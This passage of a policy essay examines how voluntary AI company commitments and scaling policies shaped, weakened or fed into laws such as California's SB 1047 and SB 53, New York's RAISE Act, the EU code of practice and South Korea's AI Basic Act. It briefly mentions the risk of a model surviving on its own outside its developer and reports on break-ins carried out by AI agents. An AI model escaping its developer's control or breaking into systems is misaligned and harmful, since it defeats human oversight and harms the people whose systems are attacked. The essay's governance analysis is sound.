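| Google | None reported | None reported | Yes | None reported |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Not among its seven flaws | Yes | Yes, the main argument | Only as a constitutional objection |
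| Lofgren and Eshoo | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pelosi | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |

Federal testing agreements played no visible part in the campaign. Most of these letters had already gone out by 29 August, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to new models before release.

### Anthropic's amendments

Anthropic's company policy influenced SB 1047 more than any pledge the bill's opponents cited. In a letter to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee on 23 July, Anthropic (2024) refused to support the bill unless legislators changed it. The company wrote that the private sector lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, and it did not argue that voluntary commitments were enough. It noted that the bill's protocols resembled the safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind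 and the start-up Magic had adopted and that the Seoul signatories had promised to publish.

Anthropic proposed that SB 1047 require every large developer to publish a safety protocol but let each company decide what its protocol contained. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a developer failed to write, publish or follow its protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, a court would consider the quality of the protocol in deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Anthropic also wanted to abolish the planned Frontier Model Division, narrow the whistleblower protections, and give developers 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents.

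Anthropic argued partly from its own experience. Its leaders had spent months drafting its scaling policy, yet applying it to a single product launch had revealed many ambiguities. The company argued that a state agency with less experience would probably do worse and could lock the industry into poor practices. This is a fair objection to detailed technical rules, but a weaker one to outside audits, which can find ambiguities in a company's rules before an accident exposes them.

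Legislators accepted many of the changes. They dropped the new division, removed the threat of perjury charges and limited when the attorney general could sue before any harm occurred. In a second letter, sent to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. It still worried about binding requirements for auditors, the short reporting deadline, and the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred.

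The amendments are some evidence that voluntary practice weakened the bill. Anthropic could offer legislators a working alternative to state standards because companies had already written their own frameworks. But the same letter to Newsom contains one of the best arguments for a law, which is that some companies had adopted no framework, others had been vague about theirs, and nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its safety tests.

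### The supporters' use of the pledges

Wiener and his allies relied on the pledges more than their opponents did. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) told Lofgren that the bill's core was to make the largest companies perform the safety tests they had "repeatedly committed to perform". He cited the promises made to the White House and at Seoul as proof that suitable standards already existed. Gandhi made the same point in *Setting the Record Straight*, written for Encode Justice, a youth organisation that co-sponsored the bill.

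Supporters of a legal duty to test models could argue that it would cost little because developers had already promised to test, and opponents could argue that the same promise made it redundant. If every developer kept its word, the duty would indeed cost little and add little. Its value lies in binding developers that never sign, do less than they promised, or change their minds under pressure from a competitor. An opponent who thinks the duty redundant therefore has to explain why it would also be expensive enough to drive companies out of California.

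Wiener also answered the other objections. The bill applied to any developer doing business in California, so moving its headquarters to Texas would not exempt a company. The shutdown duty covered only copies in the developer's possession, so it did not require anyone to switch off a model that others had downloaded. He also pointed out that Sam Altman had recommended licensing, a much stricter measure, to the US Senate in 2023. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) likewise stressed that the bill created no licensing regime, and described the bill as "the bare minimum".

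Some of the opposition rested on misreadings of the bill. Critics claimed developers would have to guarantee that no use of a model could cause a catastrophe, but the bill at that stage required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full certainty, according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*. Legislators later amended the bill, partly to satisfy people who had misread it.

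The bill did not fail for lack of public support. Gandhi cited a poll in which 77 per cent of likely California voters supported it. As a sponsor, Gandhi had reason to cite a favourable poll, and few voters probably knew the bill's details, but nobody has produced a comparable poll showing that Californians thought company promises were sufficient.

### Newsom's reasons

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave four reasons for rejecting the bill:

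- By covering only the largest and most expensive models, it could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous or more so.
- It ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and so imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large model.
- It did not rest on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their abilities were developing, and might not keep pace with them.
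- It might curtail innovation that benefits the public.

Newsom did not cite company commitments among his reasons for vetoing SB 1047. He pointed to work that might inform a better law, including guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was developing and risk studies by his own agencies. Companies could ignore the institute's guidance, so he was relying partly on a voluntary system, but on government guidance rather than company pledges. He also rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress did not act, and he insisted that consequences for bad actors be "clear and enforceable".

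Newsom's later conduct casts doubt on the first two reasons. The law he signed a year later also applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, regardless of their use. He may have accepted this crude threshold because the new duties were lighter. But if smaller models had really been his main worry, he would have had reason to ask for a broader law.

The fourth reason fits better with what Newsom did before and after the veto. Twelve days before it, at a conference in San Francisco, he said he worried that the bill would have a chilling effect, particularly on open-source developers. The veto message opens with the fact that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk had cautiously supported it. Lobbying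 and the fear of losing business explain the veto more simply than voluntary commitments do.

Wiener nevertheless saw the pledges as part of the problem. In Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), he responds to the veto by saying that industry commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". He was describing what remained after the veto, not what caused it. Lofgren welcomed the decision and said that Congress and the administration were both "moving on AI governance", according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*. Neither Congress nor the administration later produced a lasting federal rule on frontier models.

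### A lighter law a year later

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that experts would help the state devise guardrails, the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported. The experts included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. The group's final report, in June 2025, recommended more transparency, whistleblower protections, incident reporting and some outside checking of companies' claims.

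Wiener had introduced Senate Bill 53 that January as a narrower bill on whistleblowers and public computing, and he then rewrote it to follow much of this advice. His office said the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments" to put competitors on an equal footing. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

SB 53 requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents. The law protects whistleblowers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. It contains no duty to take reasonable care, no shutdown requirement and no ban on releasing a dangerous model. Wiener's July draft would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that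 requirement before the final vote.

SB 53 is close to what Anthropic, one of the companies it regulates, proposed in July 2024. Each developer chooses the contents of its framework, and the state mainly enforces publication, honesty and compliance with the developer's own rules. The normal deadline for reporting an incident is 15 days, as Anthropic had asked. But SB 53 is weaker on liability because it omits the other half of the proposal, under which a poor framework would have counted against a developer after a catastrophe.

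The bill's opponents had been willing to accept much of what survived. Lofgren and Eshoo had supported SB 1047's whistleblower protections, public computing cluster and reporting requirements. The companies' frameworks helped produce this agreement, since a developer has little reason to fight a requirement to do what it already does. The frameworks may also have steered legislators towards the weaker law.

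### OpenAI's request of August 2025

In August 2025, while SB 53 was still before the legislature, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom urging California to treat a developer as compliant with the state's requirements if it had signed a comparable framework, such as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This went further than OpenAI's 2024 case against SB 1047, which had cited voluntary commitments as background, because it would have let a voluntary agreement satisfy the law.

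Lehane had a reasonable concern about duplication. Several states were considering similar rules, and filing much the same report in different formats costs a company money without making anyone safer. Federal testers can also draw on classified weapons knowledge that state agencies lack.

The two routes would have offered very different protection. Signing the European code is voluntary, but it helps a company show compliance with the AI Act, whose regulators can issue fines. No such law supports a federal testing agreement. Officials can examine a model under one, but the company doesn't have to fix what they find, and either side can end the agreement. A developer could therefore have met a binding duty by signing a testing agreement that nobody could enforce. Neither route would have provided California's emergency office with incident reports or protected Californian employees who spoke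 up.

The legislature did not accept the request, but it adopted a narrower version of the idea. SB 53 lets the state's emergency office designate a federal rule or guidance document on incident reporting that is at least as strict as the state's own requirement. A developer that follows the designated standard satisfies that one duty, but signing a voluntary agreement is not enough. OpenAI's letter is the clearest case of a company trying to substitute voluntary agreements for a state law, and the attempt largely failed.

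### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act lost its strongest provision after the legislature passed it. The June 2025 version would have barred developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after its sponsors agreed to replace much of the text with language modelled on SB 53. The maximum penalties fell to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is stricter than California's, and created an office to oversee the law.

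Hochul modeled her changes on California's statute, so any effect of company promises on New York was indirect. Once California had written the companies' practice into law, its text was a natural compromise for a governor who wanted to sign a bill without imposing stricter rules than Silicon Valley's home state. The industry also had a strong interest in identical rules across states. Trump's order against "onerous" state AI laws, issued days before Hochul signed, gave her another reason for caution.

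Illinois moved back towards SB 1047. Governor J. B. Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, and it requires outside audits from 2028.

| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | State laws that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | California and New York: more than 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties limited to developers with revenue above $500 million |
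| Written safety rules | Publish and follow a protocol, and take reasonable care | California and New York: publish and follow the company's own framework |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No such ban in California; Hochul's changes removed New York's |
| Shutdown | Required for copies the developer controls | Not required in California or New York |
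| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Illinois: from 2028; none required in California or New York |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | California: 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life; New York: 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of training computation, then 30 per cent | California: $1 million per violation; New York: $1 million, then $3 million |
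| Start | January 2025, with audits from 2026 | California: January 2026; New York: January 2027; Illinois: signed July 2026 |

The veto delayed California's first frontier law by a year, but the lost duties matter more than the delay. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $20 million to $1 million, which is less than a day's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. The later laws also added some requirements that SB 1047 lacked. California's, for example, requires large developers to give the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. That duty could matter a great deal if companies keep their most capable systems in-house, as OpenAI did with one in 2026.

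Of SB 1047's requirements, outside audits took the longest to return in state law. SB 1047 would have required them from 2026 and the July 2025 draft of SB 53 from 2030, but the first audit requirement to take effect will be the one in Illinois. The companies' promises do little to explain that gap, because the White House and Seoul pledges did not commit them to yearly audits of their own compliance. Where SB 1047 included a duty that the pledges did not cover, the duty more likely disappeared because companies opposed it and governors did not want to fight them.

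## Company scaling policies as models for law or substitutes for it

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow safety rules they write themselves. Companies had been writing such rules since September 2023, when Anthropic published the first scaling policy. Supporters of these policies expected them to help bring about regulation, while critics expected governments to accept them instead of regulation.

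### How a scaling policy works

METR explained how a scaling policy works with the example of biological weapons. The company sets a capability threshold, such as the ability to walk a user through developing a weapon, and regularly tests its models for that ability. If a model crosses the threshold, the company must restrict it reliably enough that no user can get such help, and secure it well enough that nobody can steal its weights. Until the restrictions are in place, the company must not use the model, even internally. If its security falls short, it must protect the weights as well as it can and stop developing similar models until its security improves.

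METR thought scaling policies could win over both people who wanted to halt AI development and people who thought it was too early to worry, because a company would stop only if its tests found a danger.

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into "AI Safety Levels". Anthropic (2026) says it defined levels 2 and 3 in detail but left the higher levels largely blank, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about the models that would need them. It activated level 3 in May 2025. To meet that standard, it developed classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs and block material that could help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to do this work. That is the company's own judgement, but a written rule can plausibly get busy departments to cooperate on work none of them would have prioritised.

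The design depends on tests that give a clear answer, and Anthropic's often did not. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But passing those tests doesn't show that a model would help someone make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they end. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards when it was unsure, but found that its uncertainty was a weak argument for asking other companies or governments to act.

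### The case that policies lead to law

METR saw voluntary policies as practice for regulation. Companies could try out tests and safeguards quickly, and legislators could later draw on the companies' experience and hire people who had done the work. METR did not expect governments simply to copy the policies, since outsiders would probably want higher standards than developers had set for themselves.

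Paul Christiano, a researcher whom METR credits with much of the thinking behind scaling policies, argued in October 2023 that voluntary action was not enough and that a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately. He thought published policies would still help because they would show officials what companies were already doing, give critics something specific to attack, and make it respectable to say that AI needs serious precautions. He said he would have significant reservations about the policies if he thought they made regulation harder. He also noted that people usually discussed them where the likely alternative was less action, not more.

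Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea and is married to Anthropic's president, made a similar case that month. He expected company policies to serve as a minimum for regulation if the public demanded strict rules. If the public did not, he thought it would still be an achievement to get the industry to accept that some dangers would justify a pause. He acknowledged that governments might not regulate, or might do no more than write the companies' policies into law, but thought this risk was relatively low and worth taking.

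These arguments imply a sequence. One company writes a policy and learns how to follow it, rivals copy it, and outsiders compare the results. A government then recommends the practice or asks the whole industry to commit to it. Finally, a legislature makes it compulsory. If companies object that the duty is impractical, the legislature can point to those already doing it.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's scaling policy within a few months of it. The British government issued guidance on "responsible capability scaling" in October 2023. *Responsible Scaling*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, compared Anthropic's policy with that guidance and recommended that companies define risk thresholds others could verify. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 promised such frameworks too. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research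 organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund regard these frameworks as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and Europe.

The best evidence that legislators treated a voluntary practice, and its gaps, as a reason to pass a law is the text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The legislature found that major developers had already made publishing a framework "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. It concluded that the state needed mandatory reporting.

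The finding does not show that California would have had no law without the companies' policies. The legislature had passed the much stricter SB 1047 a year earlier, so it already wanted to regulate. Company practice probably explains more about what SB 53 contains than about why it exists.

### The case that they head law off

Simeon Campos, who was then working on international AI standards, thought the policies skipped the first step of ordinary risk management, deciding how much risk is acceptable. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), he pointed out that Anthropic had called it "unlikely" that a level 3 model could survive on its own outside the company. The word might mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand, so nobody could hold Anthropic to it. American nuclear regulators require reactor designs in which core damage would occur no more than about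 once in 10,000 years.

Christiano granted that the first tests were rough, but he valued them because a specific test, unlike a vague promise to be careful, gave outsiders something to criticise. Engineers understand reactors far better than anyone understands AI models, but Campos argued that the nuclear industry began estimating the odds of rare accidents with little data and improved with practice. Anthropic's later trouble with its biology tests bears out Campos's worry that the thresholds would not bind. It also suggests that a numerical limit would have been hard to apply, since a company that cannot tell whether its model helps weapon-makers cannot estimate how often it would.

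Campos also attacked what he called the "white knight clause". METR had suggested that a company might keep developing dangerous models if less careful rivals were doing so and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. Campos replied that every company thinks it is one of the good ones. As a safeguard, METR said the company would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Campos doubted that this would deter much, because a state that needed a company to rescue it would not be paying close attention.

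Events have supported Campos on this point. Anthropic's first policy had an exception only for an extreme emergency. Williams and Freund note that the second version, in 2024, extended it to cases where a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In 2026 Anthropic removed the general promise to pause, for much the same reason.

The criticism most relevant to displacement was that scaling policies would reassure officials. A critic who replied to Christiano argued that a company could keep scaling unless its own staff judged the risk too high, and that the policies created a perception of safety while distracting from efforts to pass laws. Campos expected companies to lobby for the weakest version, and thought policymakers would struggle to tell it from a strong one because the difference lay in technical details. He wanted the companies to call the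 policies "voluntary safety commitments" and say that governments should not adopt them as public policy.

Christiano conceded that the word "responsible" might give a false sense of security. But he thought outsiders could examine each policy and demand more, including from governments, without waiting to see whether companies were sincere.

British politics offers some evidence for each side. Under the Conservatives' 2024 conditions for legislating, trust in company policies could have delayed a law, but Labour proposed making the same policies binding.

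Campos also thought AI would become dangerous before governments could improve a weak first law. One reader replied that AI's growing economic importance would keep giving legislators new chances to regulate it, and that an early law based on scaling policies would make better ones easier to pass. Legislators did get another chance when Illinois added outside audits ten months after Newsom signed SB 53, but those audits won't begin until 2028, more than four years after Anthropic published its first policy.

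In 2026, critics of scaling policies added that the effort spent on them could have gone into campaigning for direct limits on AI development. Karnofsky answered that he had seen almost no political appetite for such limits. Both claims are hard to test. Legislators voted for a duty of reasonable care in SB 1047, but no American legislature has come close to capping the size of training runs.

### One duty in three texts

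The duty to publish and follow a safety framework appears in Anthropic's 2023 policy, in SB 53, and in the safety and security chapter of the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| | Anthropic's 2023 policy | SB 53 | EU code, safety and security chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Anthropic promises to follow its own policy | Developers must write, implement, comply with and publish a framework | Signatories adopt a state-of-the-art framework, follow it and give it to the European AI Office |
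| Who sets the thresholds | Anthropic | The developer | The signatory, which must justify its choice |
| If a safeguard is missing | Anthropic pauses | Whatever the developer's own framework provides | The signatory proceeds only if it finds the risk acceptable |
| Changing the rules | The board approves the change and Anthropic publishes it | The developer publishes any material change, with reasons, within 30 days | The signatory updates the framework and sends the AI Office the new version |
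| Sanction | Loss of reputation | Up to $1 million per violation | Under the AI Act, up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The three texts are most alike in that the company that builds the model chooses the threshold. SB 53 requires a framework to describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of model weights, but a developer could cover all ten and still set its thresholds too high to matter. The European code leaves less room for this because its signatories must define measurable levels of risk and explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable, and officials can challenge that explanation.

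The promise to pause was the strongest part of the 2023 policy. The European text includes it, but California codified the form of a scaling policy without it. Under SB 53, a developer that released a model without adequate safeguards would break the law only if its own framework prohibited the release.

The maximum fines also differ. For a company with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion, the European maximum would be $600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, so the state would have to prove 600 violations to match it.

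Under SB 53, a developer can change its own legal duties by publishing a new framework and a reason for it. This gives cautious company lawyers a motive to promise less, since the attorney general could enforce every extra promise. The law limits this a little by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. It still allows vague commitments.

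A company can also keep its ambitious promises out of the document it writes for the state. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that the company meets legal requirements such as SB 53's through separate compliance documents. Anthropic could therefore abandon a promise in its scaling policy without necessarily changing the framework that California enforces. The legal definition of catastrophic risk is also broader in places than the company's own list. For example, it covers help with radiological and nuclear weapons, categories that Williams and Freund found Anthropic had dropped from its 2026 policy.

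### How a copied law can fix a low standard

In 2026 Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, observed that governments find it much easier to require practices AI developers already follow than new ones. In his experience, policymakers care enormously about whether a safety practice is feasible without slowing the industry. If he is right, company policies can help a law pass while limiting what it contains.

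SB 53 shows signs of this. Legislators removed a requirement for yearly outside audits, which few companies were already paying for. Even the draft had delayed the audits until 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Other late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and let developers report risks from models used only internally to the state in confidence, rather than to the public, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature.

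Copying company practice only partly explains the weak result. Legislators passed SB 1047, which went well beyond what companies were doing, but Newsom vetoed it. A modest duty can still be worth having because it binds developers that never promised anything.

A low standard does the most harm when it is hard to raise. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year from 2027, but only to the definitions of which models and companies the law covers, not to how good a framework has to be. The legislature would have to pass another law to require better frameworks, and developers could again object that no company had tried what it was proposing.

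### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic replaced its scaling policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. Under earlier versions, it would pause development and release if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep the level 3 protections it already has. Security against well-resourced state hackers, which the old policy had treated as Anthropic's own future duty, is now a recommendation to the industry.

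Anthropic's collective-action argument for the change was that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one stopped to improve its safeguards while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

The argument that a pause by one company would increase risk depends on how its rivals react. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three companies each add 2 percentage points to the yearly risk of a catastrophe. If one pauses and the others carry on as before, the total falls from 6 points to 4. The pause increases the total only if the other two companies' combined risk rises from 4 points to more than 6, an increase of over 50 per cent. That could happen if the paused company's customers moved to its rivals and funded their next models,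 or if its safety research had been protecting everyone. But a company that wants to keep going has an obvious interest in believing that it would happen.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models able to compress two years of AI progress into one. If it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such models can make that case, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. The most likely situation is probably a close race in which some rivals are careful and others are not, and Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case. Its position resembles the successful strategy in Han and colleagues' model, in which players took precautions only alongside others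 who had signed a commitment, but Anthropic's rivals have not signed one that carries a penalty.

The new policy adds two kinds of public document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals that Anthropic will grade itself on but does not treat as firm commitments. Risk Reports, published every three to six months, will assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including some used only internally, and explain why the company decided to proceed. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. If the decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as risky, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve it too. Anthropic must have an outside expert review a report only if it covers an extremely capable model and the public version leaves out important information.

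Williams and Freund note that Risk Reports contain broadly the same information that developers must already send to California and that signatories of the European code must give to the AI Office. By 2026, regulation that had begun by copying company practice was probably also shaping it.

SB 53 probably did not cause Anthropic to promise less in version 3.0 of its scaling policy. The law took effect less than eight weeks before that version, but Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, seven months before Newsom signed the law.

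Anthropic named slow government action as one reason for giving up part of its promise. It had hoped that by the time its models reached the higher levels, governments would see the danger and help companies meet standards that none could meet alone. Instead, it wrote, policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and discussion of safety had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level". This reverses the usual account of displacement, because the lack of government action weakened a voluntary commitment.

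### What the change told governments

Williams and Freund considered three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the promise and paused, and fallen behind its rivals. It could have kept the promise and used the exception when the time came, but then it would have been tempted to play down the risk of its own models. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they thought was the best option. They worried most that if Anthropic admitted to unacceptable danger in a Risk Report, this would not cause the alarm that breaking a promise to pause would have caused. They also feared that other companies would weaken their policies without adding any new transparency.

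They argued that if only collective action can contain the risk, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for binding rules.

Karnofsky accepted that officials might conclude from the change either that strict safeguards are unrealistic, since even a company that recommends them won't adopt them alone, or that safety cannot be left to companies. He thought both conclusions were largely true and saw little value in hiding either. Critics in the online debate complained that the second conclusion got only one sentence in a very long post, and that a company forced by competition to drop a safeguard should be demanding help from governments as loudly as it could. One compared Anthropic to a meat-eater preaching veganism. A defender answered that the company was building support for legislation by publishing its risks, inviting outside reviewers and describing the rules the whole industry needs.

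People also disagreed about how firm the promise had ever been. One critic recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky said that a voluntary pause without regulation had never been a core goal of scaling policies. Williams and Freund had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, but they found that many people had taken the promise as binding and that Anthropic had failed to correct them.

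This matters for displacement because an official who wrongly thinks a promise is firm will overvalue it. In the hypothetical testing example, the promise was worth accepting only if the company kept its word at least 86 per cent of the time. Anyone who thought in 2023 that a real pause was that likely should have thought it less likely by 2026.

Legislators do not seem to have taken version 3.0 as a reason to stop regulating. Illinois enacted its audit requirement five months later, and in September 2026 the Senate was negotiating over whether the government could go to court to block a release. The summer's break-ins by AI agents probably did more to keep legislators working on regulation than anything in a company policy.

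One reader in the debate asked what kind of regulation would have prevented Anthropic from dropping its promise, since Europe already seemed to have such regulation. The safety and security chapter, which Anthropic signed in 2025, allows a company to proceed with a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Anthropic still makes that judgement itself, but in Europe it has to justify it to a regulator.

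## The same companies under different national laws

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 allow a comparison between governments, because the companies made the same promises to all of them. Of four participants in the Seoul summit, the European Union and South Korea now have binding laws, Canada's bill failed and its voluntary code remains, and Australia dropped one proposal for mandatory rules and later announced another. The promises alone can't explain these differences, but how each government used them might.

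The Seoul promises came too late to affect the EU's AI Act, because national governments gave the act final approval on the day the companies signed. But the White House pledges were ten months old by then, and the G7 countries had published their own voluntary code for AI developers in October 2023. A few weeks later, three European governments tried to make a voluntary approach the basis of the AI Act.

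### The plan to replace duties with codes

The European Parliament's June 2023 version of the AI Act would have required every developer of a foundation model (a general model on which other companies build products) to assess and reduce foreseeable risks. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed removing such duties. According to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023), their joint paper opposed statutory rules for foundation models and offered "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for an interim period. Euractiv (2023) reported that the proposal initially included no sanctions. The codes would bind only companies that signed them, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*.

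Governments have rarely proposed so openly to replace binding rules with voluntary commitments. The three governments objected to imposing untested rules, but they also had companies to protect. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were building foundation models and had lobbied against the duties.

The proposal failed mainly because the three governments needed the support of Parliament and other member states. An EU law requires the agreement of both Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, and Parliament's negotiators would not accept an act without duties on foundation models. France, Germany and Italy have nearly half of the EU's population, but a blocking minority in the Council needs at least four countries. If they had held out, the whole act could also have failed, because Parliament would soon break up for the June 2024 elections. In an open letter in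 late November, researchers warned the German government that leaving out foundation models would be a historic failure. On 8 December, negotiators agreed on binding duties for these models.

The paper may still have weakened the law. The final act requires developers to assess and reduce large-scale risks only for the most capable models, which are presumed to include any trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. For other models, developers mainly have to provide documentation and respect copyright. But Spain, which was chairing the Council's negotiations, had already suggested dividing models into tiers in October, so the three governments were not the only source of the narrower duties.

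### A voluntary code with a law behind it

The final act also provided for a code, but as a way of complying with the law. Developers of general-purpose models have had legal duties since 2 August 2025. Those that sign the EU's code of practice can rely on it to show compliance, and others must show compliance another way. If no adequate code had been ready in time, the Commission could have written common rules itself, so companies could not escape the duties by delaying the code.

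Suppose, for illustration, that obeying the act costs a company 100 and proving compliance without the code costs another 10. Signing the code would then save the company 10, which gives it a reason to sign. If there were no act, a company that refused to sign would save the whole cost of the safeguards and risk only its reputation and a possible future law.

Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies signed at the start, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The European Commission's September 2026 list has 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Samsung, Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute signed at Seoul but are not on the list, though a company may be absent because it offers no general-purpose model in Europe.

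Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created "legal uncertainties" and went far beyond the AI Act (Euronews, 2025). Meta had signed the White House and Seoul commitments, so its refusal in Europe suggests that it expected the code to be more burdensome.

Meta still has to obey the act, but officials may treat it differently from companies that signed the code of practice. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

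The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. It can now demand documents, test a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict or withdraw a model from the European market, and impose the act's fines. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The code could still weaken the law in practice. The act states its duties in general terms and leaves much of the detail to the code, so companies that influence the code can soften their duties without changing the statute. Officials who have offered signatories lighter scrutiny may also be slow to challenge a signatory's poor safety framework.

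### South Korea's law and its grace period

South Korea is a good test of whether the Seoul promises could stop a law, because its government hosted the summit. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, seven months after the companies signed and weeks after President Yoon Suk Yeol briefly declared martial law. Legislators had been working on AI bills for years and continued after the summit.

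South Korea's AI act took effect on 22 January 2026 and also applies to foreign companies, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, lists its three areas as high-impact AI, safety duties for high-performance AI, and transparency for generative AI. High-impact uses include loan screening. Companies must tell users in advance when a product uses high-impact or generative AI, and label output that is hard to distinguish from reality, according to Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI*. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and have a system for handling safety incidents. The largest foreign companies may have to appoint a representative in South Korea.

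The science ministry is deferring fines and most investigations for at least a year as part of a "minimum regulation" approach, according to the US International Trade Administration. Digital Today reported that the ministry would investigate only exceptional cases, such as deaths, human rights violations or damage to the nation. In documents quoted by IAPP, the ministry described the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium".

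The penalties are also small. Failing to label AI-generated content can bring a fine of up to 30 million won, or about $20,400. Annual revenue of 1 trillion won ($662 million) is enough on its own to require a foreign company to have a Korean representative, and a company of that size takes in $20,400 in about 16 minutes.

Part of the delay came from poor preparation. The act required the government to set up committees and write detailed rules before January 2026, but the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* judged the government's preparations insufficient. The ministry also wanted to promote AI adoption, and IAPP notes that the government renamed the law's main oversight body the National AI Strategy Committee. Poor preparation and the push for adoption explain the lenient start better than company promises do. The ministry can end the grace period without another vote in the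 National Assembly, so even a weakly enforced statute gives officials more power than a voluntary code does.

### Canada's bridge to a law

Canada proposed AI legislation before it launched a voluntary code. The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which also contained privacy reforms. In September 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, launched a voluntary code for organisations that develop or manage generative AI, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct* (2023).

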